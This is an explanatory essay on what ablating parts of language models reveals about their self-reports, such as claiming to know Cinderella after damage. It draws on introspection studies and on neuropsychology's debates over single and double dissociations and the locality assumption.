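# What damaging parts of a language model can and cannot show about its self-knowledge

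## What is damaged, and what is the model asked about itself?

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network does by removing it, or replacing its output, and observing what changes. Neurologists have long drawn similar conclusions about the brain from patients who lost an ability after a stroke or a wound. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is much easier to study this way because an experimenter can switch off any part, test the model, and switch the part on again. Most ablation experiments measure how well the damaged model performs a task. Fewer examine its self-reports, which are its statements about its own knowledge, abilities, internal state or condition. A self-report counts as self-knowledge only when it is correct and would change if the fact about the model changed.

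A self-report is hard to interpret when the damage leaves it unchanged. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) contains an example. The experimenters switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, until the model's text resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. With 101 of its 1,600 heads off, Llama-2-13B-chat, one of the eleven models they tested, tried to tell the story of Cinderella and produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." When asked "Do you know the story of Cinderella?", the intact model says yes. With the same 101 heads off, the model still answered "Yes, I am familiar with the story of Cinder", which breaks off only because the experimenters limited that answer to twelve tokens, or word pieces.

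The damaged model could no longer tell the story, but it still claimed to know it. One possible reason is independence, meaning that the claim never used those heads, even in the intact model. Another is redundancy, where the heads helped produce the claim but other parts were already doing the same job, and either set was enough. A third is self-repair, where the heads mattered but later parts of the model changed their output in response to the loss, which offset some of the damage. All three would produce the same "Yes", so telling them apart takes further experiments, such as removing several parts together.

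The search for damaging sets of heads rejected any set whose removal made the model answer "no" to the question about Cinderella. Answering "Yes" was therefore almost a requirement for a set to be selected, and the example is not evidence of how often a model keeps making this kind of claim after damage.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it, so each layer receives the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

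Attention heads do part of the writing. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, a head works in three steps:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

An attention head computes a value vector $v_j$ for each token. For token $i$, it mixes the values of the tokens up to and including $i$, using weights $A_{ij}$ that set how much each token $j$ contributes. It then multiplies the mixture by its output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at token $i$. The other additions to the residual stream come from MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers, which many papers call "feed-forward" layers. An MLP layer moves no information between tokens. It runs each token's vector separately through many simple units called neurons and adds the result back to the same token.

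Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Normalisation matters for ablation because removing one contribution from the stream changes the divisor, and with it the size of everything that remains.

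After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions, including one from each attention head and MLP layer, once the final normalisation has set their common scale. For a yes-or-no self-report, the relevant quantity is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", which each part of the model can raise or lower. A part can also affect this difference indirectly by changing what later parts write, so the effect of removing it may not match its direct contribution.

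### What to put in the gap

An experimenter who removes a head's contribution has to replace it with something, even if only zeros, and the choice affects the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on a text $x$ into its average over some reference set of texts, $\mu$, and the deviation from that average on this particular text, $\delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation, which many papers call activation patching, substitutes the head's output on some other text $x'$, so that $\mu + \delta(x)$ becomes $\mu + \delta(x')$.

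Zero ablation is thorough, but zero has no special status in the model. Later layers were trained alongside a head that nearly always writes something, so setting its output to zero can put them in a state that never occurred in training. Some of the resulting harm then has little to do with the head's normal job. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. It also mentions optimal ablation, which inserts whichever constant does the least harm to the model's predictions.

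Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual working range, but they can miss a head's role in a self-report. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that both methods delete the information that varies across the reference texts and preserve the information that is constant. Suppose every reference text is the question "Do you know the story of …?" with a different title. Mean ablation then removes what a head writes about the title, but keeps whatever it writes because the text is a yes-or-no question about the model's knowledge. If that constant part produces the "Yes", the report will survive the ablation even though the head is responsible for it.

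Researchers have established fairly well how much such choices affect results. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of this type and found that no two had made the same set of choices about what to ablate, what to replace it with, and at which tokens. When they varied these choices themselves, the scores changed a lot. *Thinking Sparks!* reports first trying several forms of mean ablation, which often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and then returning to replacing outputs with zeros.

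### Damage at every word, or at a few

If an attention head's output matrix $W_O$ is set to zero, then $h_i = W_O r_i$ is zero for every token $i$, whatever the text and whatever the head attended to. Deleting a head's output weights therefore has the same effect as zeroing its output at every position. The first is a weight ablation, which edits the model's stored parameters, and the second is an activation ablation, which interferes with one run of the model. The Cinderella experimenters used activation ablation, zeroing each chosen head's contribution at every token of the prompt and the answer, but deleting those heads' output weights would have had the same effect.

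The equivalence holds for the output weights, but other weight edits behave differently. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged seven kinds of weight matrix, four in the attention layers and three in the MLP layers, at severities from 25% to 100%. One of the seven is the query matrix, which helps set the attention weights $A_{ij}$. Zeroing that matrix completely makes all the head's attention scores equal, so the head still writes a plain average over the tokens so far, which may do more harm than writing nothing.

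Damage to the weights affects every token the model reads and writes, so when the model is asked about itself, the damage can impair the ability it is asked about, its reading of the question, and its production of the answer all at once. In the Llama-2 results, the damage seems to impair more than storytelling. On fifteen short comprehension and repetition items from a clinical-style test, Llama-2-13B-chat gets eight right when intact and two with the 101 heads turned off. On multiple-choice questions in world history, the two Llama-2 models score 68% and 72% when intact. Turning off any of the aphasia-producing sets of heads lowers both scores to between 20% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%.

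The same experimenters also tested when the damage takes effect. They restored the heads' normal outputs while the model read the prompt and left the heads off only while it wrote. In 53 of 54 cases the aphasia-like answer disappeared. For the 101 heads of Llama-2-13B-chat, a trained classifier's probability for Broca's aphasia (halting, fragmentary speech) fell from 0.89 to 0.001, and the score on the short items rose from two to seven. Most of the harm therefore happens during reading. This makes the sensible "Yes" more puzzling, since the model read the question about Cinderella with the same heads off.

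An activation ablation can be much narrower. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied models that state how confident they are in an answer. It replaced the residual stream at a single token position with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the stated confidence at two positions but had no effect at a neighbouring control position. This kind of ablation doesn't change how the model processes the earlier text, so a change in the report is easier to attribute to the reporting itself. However, attention heads at later tokens can still retrieve information from any position that was not ablated, so an unchanged report shows less after a narrow ablation than after a broad one.

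### Four things to ask a model about

Checking a model's reply to "Do you know the story of Cinderella?" requires testing whether it knows the story. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests for language models, contains 453 items of this sort. The model first states whether it knows the answer and then has to give it. Its statement counts as accurate if it says "yes" and then answers correctly, or says "no" and then fails to.

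Questions about ability are different from questions about knowledge, because someone can know a thing without being able to use it. People with Broca's aphasia, for example, often understand a story far better than they can tell it. The damage visible in the Cinderella experiment was to an ability, but the question was about knowledge. "Can you tell me the story?" would have matched the damage more closely, but the experimenters did not ask it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did ask undamaged models about ability, by having them predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, though most still distinguished likely successes from likely failures better than chance.

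Experimenters can also ask a model about its present internal state, but they know the right answer in advance only if they create that state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with concept injection. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

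Finally, an experimenter can ask the model whether somebody has altered it. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits and so makes all of them slightly inexact. They asked questions such as "Are you quantized?" and "What is your weight bit-width?" Going from 16 bits to 8 made no meaningful difference to the replies. But a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, could tell the versions apart almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onward, so the information was present inside the model.

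Ablating attention heads may or may not destroy a model's knowledge of a fairy tale, and it takes work to find out whether it has. But ablation always alters the model, so a model that still denies any alteration is wrong.

### Did the fact change, and did the report?

The possible outcomes fit in a small table. It assumes that the intact model's report was correct to begin with.

| | The report stays the same | The report changes |
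|---|---|---|
| The fact about the model stays the same | Correct | Wrong: the damage reached the reporting or the reading of the question |
| The fact about the model changes | Wrong: the report did not follow the damage | Correct, if the new report fits the new fact |

A self-report that doesn't change after damage can therefore be right or wrong, and its wording doesn't show which. If the damaged model still holds the plot of Cinderella but can't produce it, its "Yes" is correct and belongs in the top row. If the damage erased the plot, the same "Yes" is wrong. The collapse in world history performance is some reason to suspect that the plot is gone, but a model that can't process a multiple-choice question will fail it even if it still holds the answer. Settling this would take questions about the plot that a damaged model can still handle, and the experimenters' tests included none.

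Even a report that changes after damage and is correct may not show self-knowledge. With five of its attention heads turned off, a small model in the same experiment, Qwen3.5-0.8B, denied knowing the story of Cinderella. But the same damage also reduced its score on short items from thirteen out of fifteen to zero, and it could no longer answer whether babysitters watch babies. Even if its denial about Cinderella was true, it could have been true by chance.

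Lindsey calls what is missing in such cases grounding. A self-description has to be grounded as well as accurate. It is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. His example of accuracy without grounding is a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model produces it because of its training, without inspecting anything, so damage to the model's layers would leave the description unchanged.

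### Three duller explanations

Independence, redundancy and self-repair are the interesting explanations of an unchanged report. Some boring ones deserve a hearing before them.

A model's self-report may stay the same because the ablation did very little. In the Cinderella experiment, switching off the heads of Llama-2-13B-chat one at a time left the story word for word the same in 1,305 of 1,600 cases. If a removal has no other measured effect, an unchanged self-report is uninformative. A fair test needs separate evidence that the damage affected the model, and removing the full set of 101 heads provides ample evidence of that.

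An ablation can also seem to have no effect because the measure is too coarse. A model that always writes the token with the highest logit will give the same answer as long as that token stays on top. Suppose "Yes" leads "No" by 4 logits and an ablation cuts the lead to 1. If these were the only two options, the probability of "Yes" would fall from 98% to 73%, but the model would still write "Yes". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, therefore advise using at least one continuous measure, such as the difference between two logits. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which by default denied in its written answers that anything had happened. When they converted the residual stream at intermediate layers into logits, they found clear signs of detection, which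 the last layers weakened. An experimenter who read only the written answers would have concluded that the model had no ability to detect injections, and so nothing to test by ablation.

The last possibility is that the model gives the same answer regardless. Intact Pythia-6.9B, another model in the Cinderella experiment, already says "No" when asked whether it knows the story. The experimenters had to drop the question for that model, since a "No" after the damage would have been uninformative. A model can also report something at a fixed rate, whether or not it is there. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the version of Gemma3-27B without assistant training reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one.

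The remedy is a control question with a different correct answer. For Cinderella, the control could be a question about a fairy tale that does not exist. If Llama-2-13B-chat, with the same 101 heads turned off, also answered "Yes" when asked if it was familiar with the invented tale, the "Yes" would be a default response, and there would be little need to explain it by redundancy or self-repair. The experimenters did not run that control.

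## What can be inferred when damage spares one ability and harms another?

Neurologists have long seen patients who lose one ability but keep another that seems closely related. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation and have used it to argue that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, or of the mind. They have disagreed for decades about whether that conclusion follows. A damaged language model that can't tell the story of Cinderella but still claims to know it looks like a similar case. Most of the old arguments apply to it too, because they concern what can be inferred from damage to any system made of parts.

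### Why one patient is not enough

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the problem in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), finds two questions in Teuber's discussion of this: whether the temporal lobes take part in visual discrimination while other areas do not (localisation), and whether they take part only in visual discrimination (dedication).

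When damage harms one ability and spares another, the result is called a single dissociation. For example, temporal-lobe damage might impair discrimination by sight but spare discrimination by touch. Teuber thought this was weak evidence that the damaged area is dedicated to sight, because sight might simply be more vulnerable to temporal-lobe damage than touch. Karl Lashley had already reported something similar in rats. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, wherever the damage fell, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. This difference is poor evidence that rats store the simpler habit in a separate part of the brain.

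Teuber therefore asked for a second patient. In a double dissociation, patient A performs normally on touch but badly on sight, and patient B, with damage in a different place, shows the reverse. Teuber called this "conclusive proof", which almost everyone since has thought too strong. Later neuropsychologists also dropped his requirement that the damage be in different places, because they were more interested in finding components of the mind than regions of the brain. With a language model, the experimenter chooses where the damage goes, so meeting Teuber's stricter requirement takes no extra work.

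The best-known example comes from research on memory. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, but his long-term learning was normal. Most psychologists in the 1960s believed that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case fits that model, since he could have lost something else that long-term memory needs. KF's normal learning despite such poor short-term memory does not fit it, and Tim Shallice, who went on to study KF with Elizabeth Warrington, at first told her that the case was theoretically impossible.

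### The resource objection, in numbers

Suppose abilities X and Y both depend on the same resource, such as a population of neurons. X needs 80% of it and Y needs 40%.

| Resource left after damage | X (needs 80%) | Y (needs 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | works | works |
| 60% | fails | works |
| 30% | fails | fails |

Suppose abilities X and Y draw on the same pool of resources, but X needs more of it. A patient with 60% of the pool left can lose X and keep Y, even though no part of the pool is specific to X. Shallice called this pattern a resource artefact. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, where the obvious explanation is that rare words are harder.

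A double dissociation rules out this simple version. A second patient who lost Y but kept X would need to have both less than 40% and at least 80% of the same pool.

Real abilities fade gradually, though, and Shallice showed in 1988 that the artefact can still arise if double dissociation is defined carelessly. If X holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while Y declines in step with the resource, two patients might score as follows.

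| | Resource left | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | 20% | 5% | 20% |

Patient A does better on X than on Y, and patient B does better on Y than on X. The two dissociations point in opposite directions, but patient B is simply more damaged and scores lower on both tasks. The pattern that a single resource cannot produce is a cross-over between patients, where A beats B on X and B beats A on Y. The proof takes one line. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the resource each patient has left, and $f_X(r)$ and $f_Y(r)$ for the scores, and assume only that losing resource never improves a score. Then

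$$f_X(r_A) > f_X(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B \;\Rightarrow\; f_Y(r_A) \ge f_Y(r_B),$$

so B cannot beat A on Y. As Davies points out, it does not help to insist that each patient's better score be in the normal range, since one patient can sit just inside that range and the other just outside it without differing much. For ablation experiments, this means that the important comparison is between two lesions on the same task. Comparing two tasks after the same lesion is more natural, but it is not enough.

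### Damage as subtraction

All of these inferences assume that when damage hits one component, the undamaged components go on working as before, so far as the loss allows. Alfonso Caramazza stated this assumption in 1986 and called it "transparency". Max Coltheart's version is that damage can delete or impair components but cannot add new ones. If the brain built a new system after an injury, we would learn about that system from a patient's performance, and very little about the normal one. Davies notes that finding a way around a loss does not by itself violate the assumption, because a patient may do so by using the original components in a new way.

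Caramazza also assumed that all healthy people share the same basic architecture. Without this assumption, patients A and B might have differed before they were injured.

Unlike two human patients, two language models can be identical before they are damaged, and an ablated model learns nothing new between the damage and the test. It is less certain that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before. Parts downstream of the damage receive unusual input and may respond in unusual ways, which is close to Martha Farah's objection to what she called the locality assumption in neuropsychology.

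### Double dissociations without separate parts

The one-line proof works for a single resource but fails for two. Suppose X needs 80% of the first resource and 40% of the second, while Y needs 40% of the first and 80% of the second. Damage that leaves 60% of the first resource harms only X, and damage that leaves 60% of the second harms only Y. This is a complete double dissociation, including the cross-over, even though both abilities use both resources. Glymour (1994) makes the same point in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, using two processing stages that every shape must pass through. The first stage handles rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second handles ovals more easily than rectangles, so a patient with a mild injury to the first can no longer process ovals, and a patient with a mild injury to the second can no longer process rectangles.

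David Plaut and Shallice built a neural network that behaves like this. It became the standard counterexample to the traditional inference after Plaut (1995) used it in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. The network learned to read 40 words by turning spelling into meaning and meaning into sound. One set of connections ran forward from the spelling units and produced a rough version of a word's meaning. Another ran from the meaning units to a "clean-up" layer and back, and refined that meaning. Removing 20% of the forward connections from the spelling units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but left concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the connections from meaning to clean-up impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

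Both sets of connections take part in reading every word. The difference arises because the designers gave concrete words more semantic features than abstract ones. During training, the network therefore formed stronger clean-up patterns for concrete words and came to depend on those patterns to read them. Reading abstract words depended more on the first approximation being right. Human patients show the same pair of deficits. One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. On the traditional reasoning, these results would be evidence for separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but Plaut's network produces both deficits without such modules.

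How much this refutes depends partly on what counts as a "module". Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), accepts the result and thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged sites modules. The double dissociation does show that the sites have different jobs. It is misleading only if one assumes that those jobs must match the two categories of word the experimenter happened to test.

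Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) gives examples from outside psychology. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns, yet both digest the two foods with the same digestive system, apart from some small chemical differences. A second example is more relevant to ablation. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. This double dissociation comes entirely from which task has a back-up for the injured part. Without an injury, the two tasks may use the legs and the right hand to exactly the same degree.

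### Damage at random

Networks can also produce double dissociations by chance. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on two tasks, damaged them, and asked whether the resulting dissociations would persist in larger networks. By Bullinaria's later account, they mostly don't. In a small network, a single connection can carry more signal than the total arriving at an output, with other connections cancelling the excess, so removing it changes the output sharply and in a random direction. Such connections were common in a network with 30 hidden units and rare in one with 100. As the networks grow, the double dissociations turn into single ones, in which the network loses exceptions before it loses items that follow a rule. Removing the artefact took tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units the task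 needed.

Even a large network can show a double dissociation without having separate modules. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 rule-following items and 20 exceptions, and showed it each exception far more often than each regular item. At a frequency ratio of around 30, removing units and removing connections reduced performance on the two kinds of item at different enough rates to produce a true cross-over. This required careful tuning of the ratio and both amounts of damage, but the combination is less artificial than it sounds, because irregular words in English tend to be frequent. Bullinaria also cites Dunn and Kirsner (1988) for the general conclusion that a double dissociation does not justify inferring separate modules.

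In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. They argued that these were just the two tails of a bell curve.

Running thousands of ablations and reporting only the most extreme results can produce a double dissociation by chance. Suppose 10,000 random lesions each lower two scores by the same amount on average, with an independent random error of 5 percentage points on each score. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the most extreme lesions will show gaps of roughly 27 points in each direction. Reporting one lesion from each extreme would give a double dissociation. If the error comes from the choice of test questions, the gaps will disappear when the same two lesions are tested on new questions. If some lesions damaged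 more of what one ability needs, the gaps will persist, but they may reflect a few individual connections rather than how the model as a whole separates the two abilities.

### What the data can identify

Glymour asked, more formally, whether an investigator who knew every possible pattern of loss could work out the normal architecture. He represented a mind as a diagram of parts joined by pathways and assumed at first that damage removes a part or pathway completely. Under that assumption, much of the architecture can be recovered. For example, two inputs (heard and written words) and two outputs (speech and writing) give four abilities. If all four run through one central hub, no patient can lose exactly one of them. A patient who has lost only the ability to write down heard words therefore rules out the simple hub and suggests an extra pathway that only this ability requires. But patterns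 of loss cannot distinguish a single part from a chain of parts that does the same work.

If damage can be partial, evidence from the same patient no longer distinguishes the two diagrams. A mild injury to the hub can remove only the ability to write down heard words, if that ability demands the most from the hub. Glymour concluded that even simple cases look hopeless without strong prior knowledge of which abilities demand most from each part.

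Davies replies that this standard is wrong. No science deduces its theories from its data, and a double dissociation supports separate components by inference to the best explanation, even if other explanations are possible. Evidence from patients only has to change how plausible competing theories are. In the 1960s, for example, the case of patient KF made it much harder to believe that there is only one path into long-term memory.

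Reading aloud is Davies's main example, and it shows how slowly evidence can shift support from one theory to another. One patient read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint". Another read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Coltheart's model explains both patterns with one route that looks up known words and another that applies spelling rules. A rival model has a direct route from spelling to sound that handles every kind of word, helped on irregular words by a second route through meaning. Researchers can damage either model in ways that imitate both patients. The rival model even allows for patients who lose the route through meaning and still read irregular words, because people could differ in how much their direct route had learned before the injury. This double dissociation therefore does not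 decide between the models, and the choice depends largely on other evidence.

I think Davies is right about the logic, but Glymour's objection is still useful as practical advice. Glymour wanted better evidence about the demands that different abilities make, and he did not consider the enterprise futile. That evidence is very hard to get from brain-damaged patients, but getting it from a language model mostly takes computing time. An experimenter can damage any site by 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, measure both abilities each time, and see whether the second ability fails a little later than the first or never fails at all. Chater, who is much more sceptical than Davies, also accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

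### Lesions in a chip

Damage experiments can mislead even when each one removes exactly one part. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502 microprocessor. The study removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

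Disabling some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling others stopped only Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation as clear as any seen in patients. Yet no transistor is dedicated to either game. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and a game fails when it needs a damaged circuit that the other games do without. The chip neither learns nor reorganises itself, so the subtraction assumption holds and cannot explain why the result is misleading. "Starting Donkey Kong" describes what the chip does for its owner and does not correspond to any unit of work inside it. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. "Knowing whether you know something" could turn out to be an equally poor guide to the parts of a language model.

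### Do damaged language models show selective deficits?

Damage to language models does, to some extent, spare one ability while harming another, though the deficits are much less tidy than those of the patients HM and KF. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the largest survey, covers five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion zeroed randomly chosen entries in one weight matrix of one layer, from a quarter of them to all of them. The 2,528 lesions yielded 112,426 scored responses to a fixed set of 20 prompts, which tested scene description, comprehension of words and sentences, and repetition of phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms used to assess aphasia.

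At least one symptom appeared in a similar share of responses after attention damage (56.8%) and MLP damage (59.4%), but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP damage produced more responses that were unclear in meaning (by 2.2 percentage points), used stock phrases (1.7) or wandered off topic (1.6), while attention damage produced relatively more problems with fluency and word form. This contrast appeared in all three families and remained when the researchers matched lesions for the total number of symptoms, so it is not just a difference in severity. Damage to early layers caused most of the grammatical symptoms, fluency problems peaked with damage about 60% of the way through the layers, and damage beyond roughly 70% had almost no effect.

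These are differences of a few points between averages over very many lesions. They show that the kind of part removed affects the kind of failure, but not that any one lesion leaves one ability normal while another collapses. The comparison with humans also gives no evidence of such selective loss in the models. In a subset of texts marked by human experts, 50 of 306 human samples matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did.

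Models trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than counterparts without that training, and ablating a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms. These limits matter for experiments with self-reports because researchers mostly ask large, instruction-trained models about self-knowledge, and small lesions are least likely to produce detectable symptoms in those models. The experimenters also had the models always pick the most likely next word, which encourages repetition loops, and the scores for individual symptoms varied somewhat depending on which model graded them.

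AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took the opposite approach and looked for the important units before damaging anything. They borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, each twelve words long, and ranked its units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. (A unit here is one entry of the residual stream after one layer; an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 131,072 of them.) They then ablated the top-ranked units in ten models and compared the damage with the effect of ablating the same number of units randomly chosen from the rest.

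Removing 0.125% of the units, about 164 in that Llama model, lowered the average score on three sets of language tests by 0.8 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.1 for random removals. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with strings like "foolfoolfool" after losing 1% of its language-selective units, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing 1% of its units at random.

This is good evidence for localisation in Teuber's sense, meaning that some units matter far more for language than most others do. The random units were not matched for how active they normally are, which may account for part of the gap. The experiment is much weaker evidence about dedication, because a proper test would need some other ability that survives when language fails. People with severe aphasia can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. But as AlKhamissi and colleagues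 point out, a language model with its language units ablated cannot understand the question, so it fails every task given in words.

The search in the other direction, for units selective for hard reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs, gave mixed results. It used similar contrasts, again in ten models. Compared with random removals, removing the reasoning units reduced performance more on harder mathematics problems than on easier ones in only three models. Removing the units for reasoning about beliefs had a specific effect in four. All the models had fewer than 14 billion parameters, and the experimenters tested each ability on a single benchmark, so this method may have missed specialised units.

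### A double dissociation between an ability and a report about it

The damaged Llama model from the Cinderella experiment does not show even half of the pattern. It still answered "Yes" after the damage, but that is no evidence that its self-knowledge survived. Its reports would have to stay accurate, and one question about one fairy tale cannot measure their accuracy.

A better test would use several hundred factual questions and ask the model, for each, whether it knows the answer. Counting how many reports turn out to be right is a poor measure. A model that always says "Yes" is right 70% of the time if it can answer 70% of the questions, and its score drops to 35% if damage halves its knowledge, though nothing about its reporting has changed. A measure that avoids this takes every pair made up of one question the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong, and counts how often the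 model gave "Yes" a higher probability for the question it answered correctly. Guessing scores 50%, and so does always giving the same reply, if ties count as half. Studies of confidence in patients with brain damage face the same need to separate the two measures. A convincing result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Questions answered correctly | Known questions told apart from unknown ones |
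|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70% | 80% |
| Lesion A | 35% | 79% |
| Lesion B | 69% | 52% |

The model scores higher with lesion B than with lesion A in the first column, but lower in the second. If both tasks depended on a single shared resource, the lesions could not produce this pattern. Both results would also have to hold on new questions, and lesion B would have to spare ordinary yes-or-no questions, such as whether babysitters watch babies. Otherwise, lesion B might only have damaged the model's handling of the yes-or-no format.

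The 79% needs a further check because damage often removes obscure facts before famous ones. A model that answers "Yes" to famous topics and "No" to obscure ones would keep a high score after lesion A without detecting any change in itself. The check uses questions that the intact model answered correctly and the damaged model gets wrong. If "Yes" becomes less likely on those questions but stays as likely on equally famous questions the damaged model can still answer, its reports are responding to the damage.

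Such a result would mean that the part removed by lesion B matters for reporting and is hardly needed for answering. It would not mean that reporting is cut off from answering, because reports can follow a loss of knowledge only if some information about the loss reaches them. A mechanism that checks the model's own attempt at an answer would produce exactly this table. The 79% also would not prove that the reports never used the part removed by lesion A. They may have relied on it until it was removed and then used another part, just as Chater's fruit picker uses the right hand every day until it is injured and then switches to the left.

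## Why can the rest of the brain hide damage, or spread it?

Damaging one part of a brain often removes more or less than that part contributed. It can disrupt distant, undamaged regions, or leave an ability unharmed because another region can supply it.

### When an intact part stops working normally

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, used the term "locality assumption" for the idea that undamaged components keep working as they did before the damage. The assumption is natural if the mind consists of "informationally encapsulated" modules, each of which works on its own inputs without drawing on what the rest of the mind knows. Farah argued that the assumption is probably false in general, because the parts of the brain constantly influence one another. Her examples were patients who lose knowledge of living things, patients who have trouble disengaging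 their visual attention, and patients who cannot consciously recognise faces.

The network for living things comes from *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991). One patient, JBR, could identify 90% of the non-living things in a set of colour pictures but only 6% of the living ones. Other patients do worse on objects than on animals. This could mean that the brain stores the two kinds of knowledge separately. Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues suggested instead that it separates knowledge of how things look from knowledge of what they do, and that people tell living things apart mostly by how they look. On this theory, JBR lost visual knowledge. But patients like JBR also tend to do badly on nonvisual facts about animals. One of them could identify only 58% of animals from descriptions such as "king of the jungle", which healthy people had rated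 easy. If the locality assumption holds, damage to visual knowledge can't cause such errors, and a separate store for living things looks necessary.

The network has 60 units for visual knowledge, 20 for functional knowledge (what a thing does or is for), and 48 more for names and pictures. It learned ten living and ten non-living things, each as a pattern of activity. On average a living thing used 16.1 visual units and 2.1 functional ones, and a non-living thing used 9.4 and 6.7. The total input to unit $i$ is

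$$\text{input}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$. Connections run in both directions, so the units of a pattern keep one another active over ten rounds of updating.

After Farah and McClelland destroyed about 60% of the visual units, the network matched names with pictures correctly for 70% of living things and 88% of non-living things. After they destroyed about 99% of the functional units instead, it was correct for 100% of living things and 73% of non-living things. The network showed a double dissociation with a true cross-over, even though it has no separate store for either category.

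They then measured how damage to the visual units affected the functional ones by comparing the functional units' activity with the correct pattern, on a scale where 1 is the match before any damage. With about 99% of the visual units gone, the match fell to 0.81 for non-living things and 0.65 for living things, even though the functional units were intact and the network had not been retrained. The functional units had lost many of their inputs, and the loss was worse for living things because most of a living thing's pattern is visual. Four variants of the network, with different training or different proportions of units, behaved the same way. So a patient can lose non-visual facts about animals through damage to visual knowledge alone.

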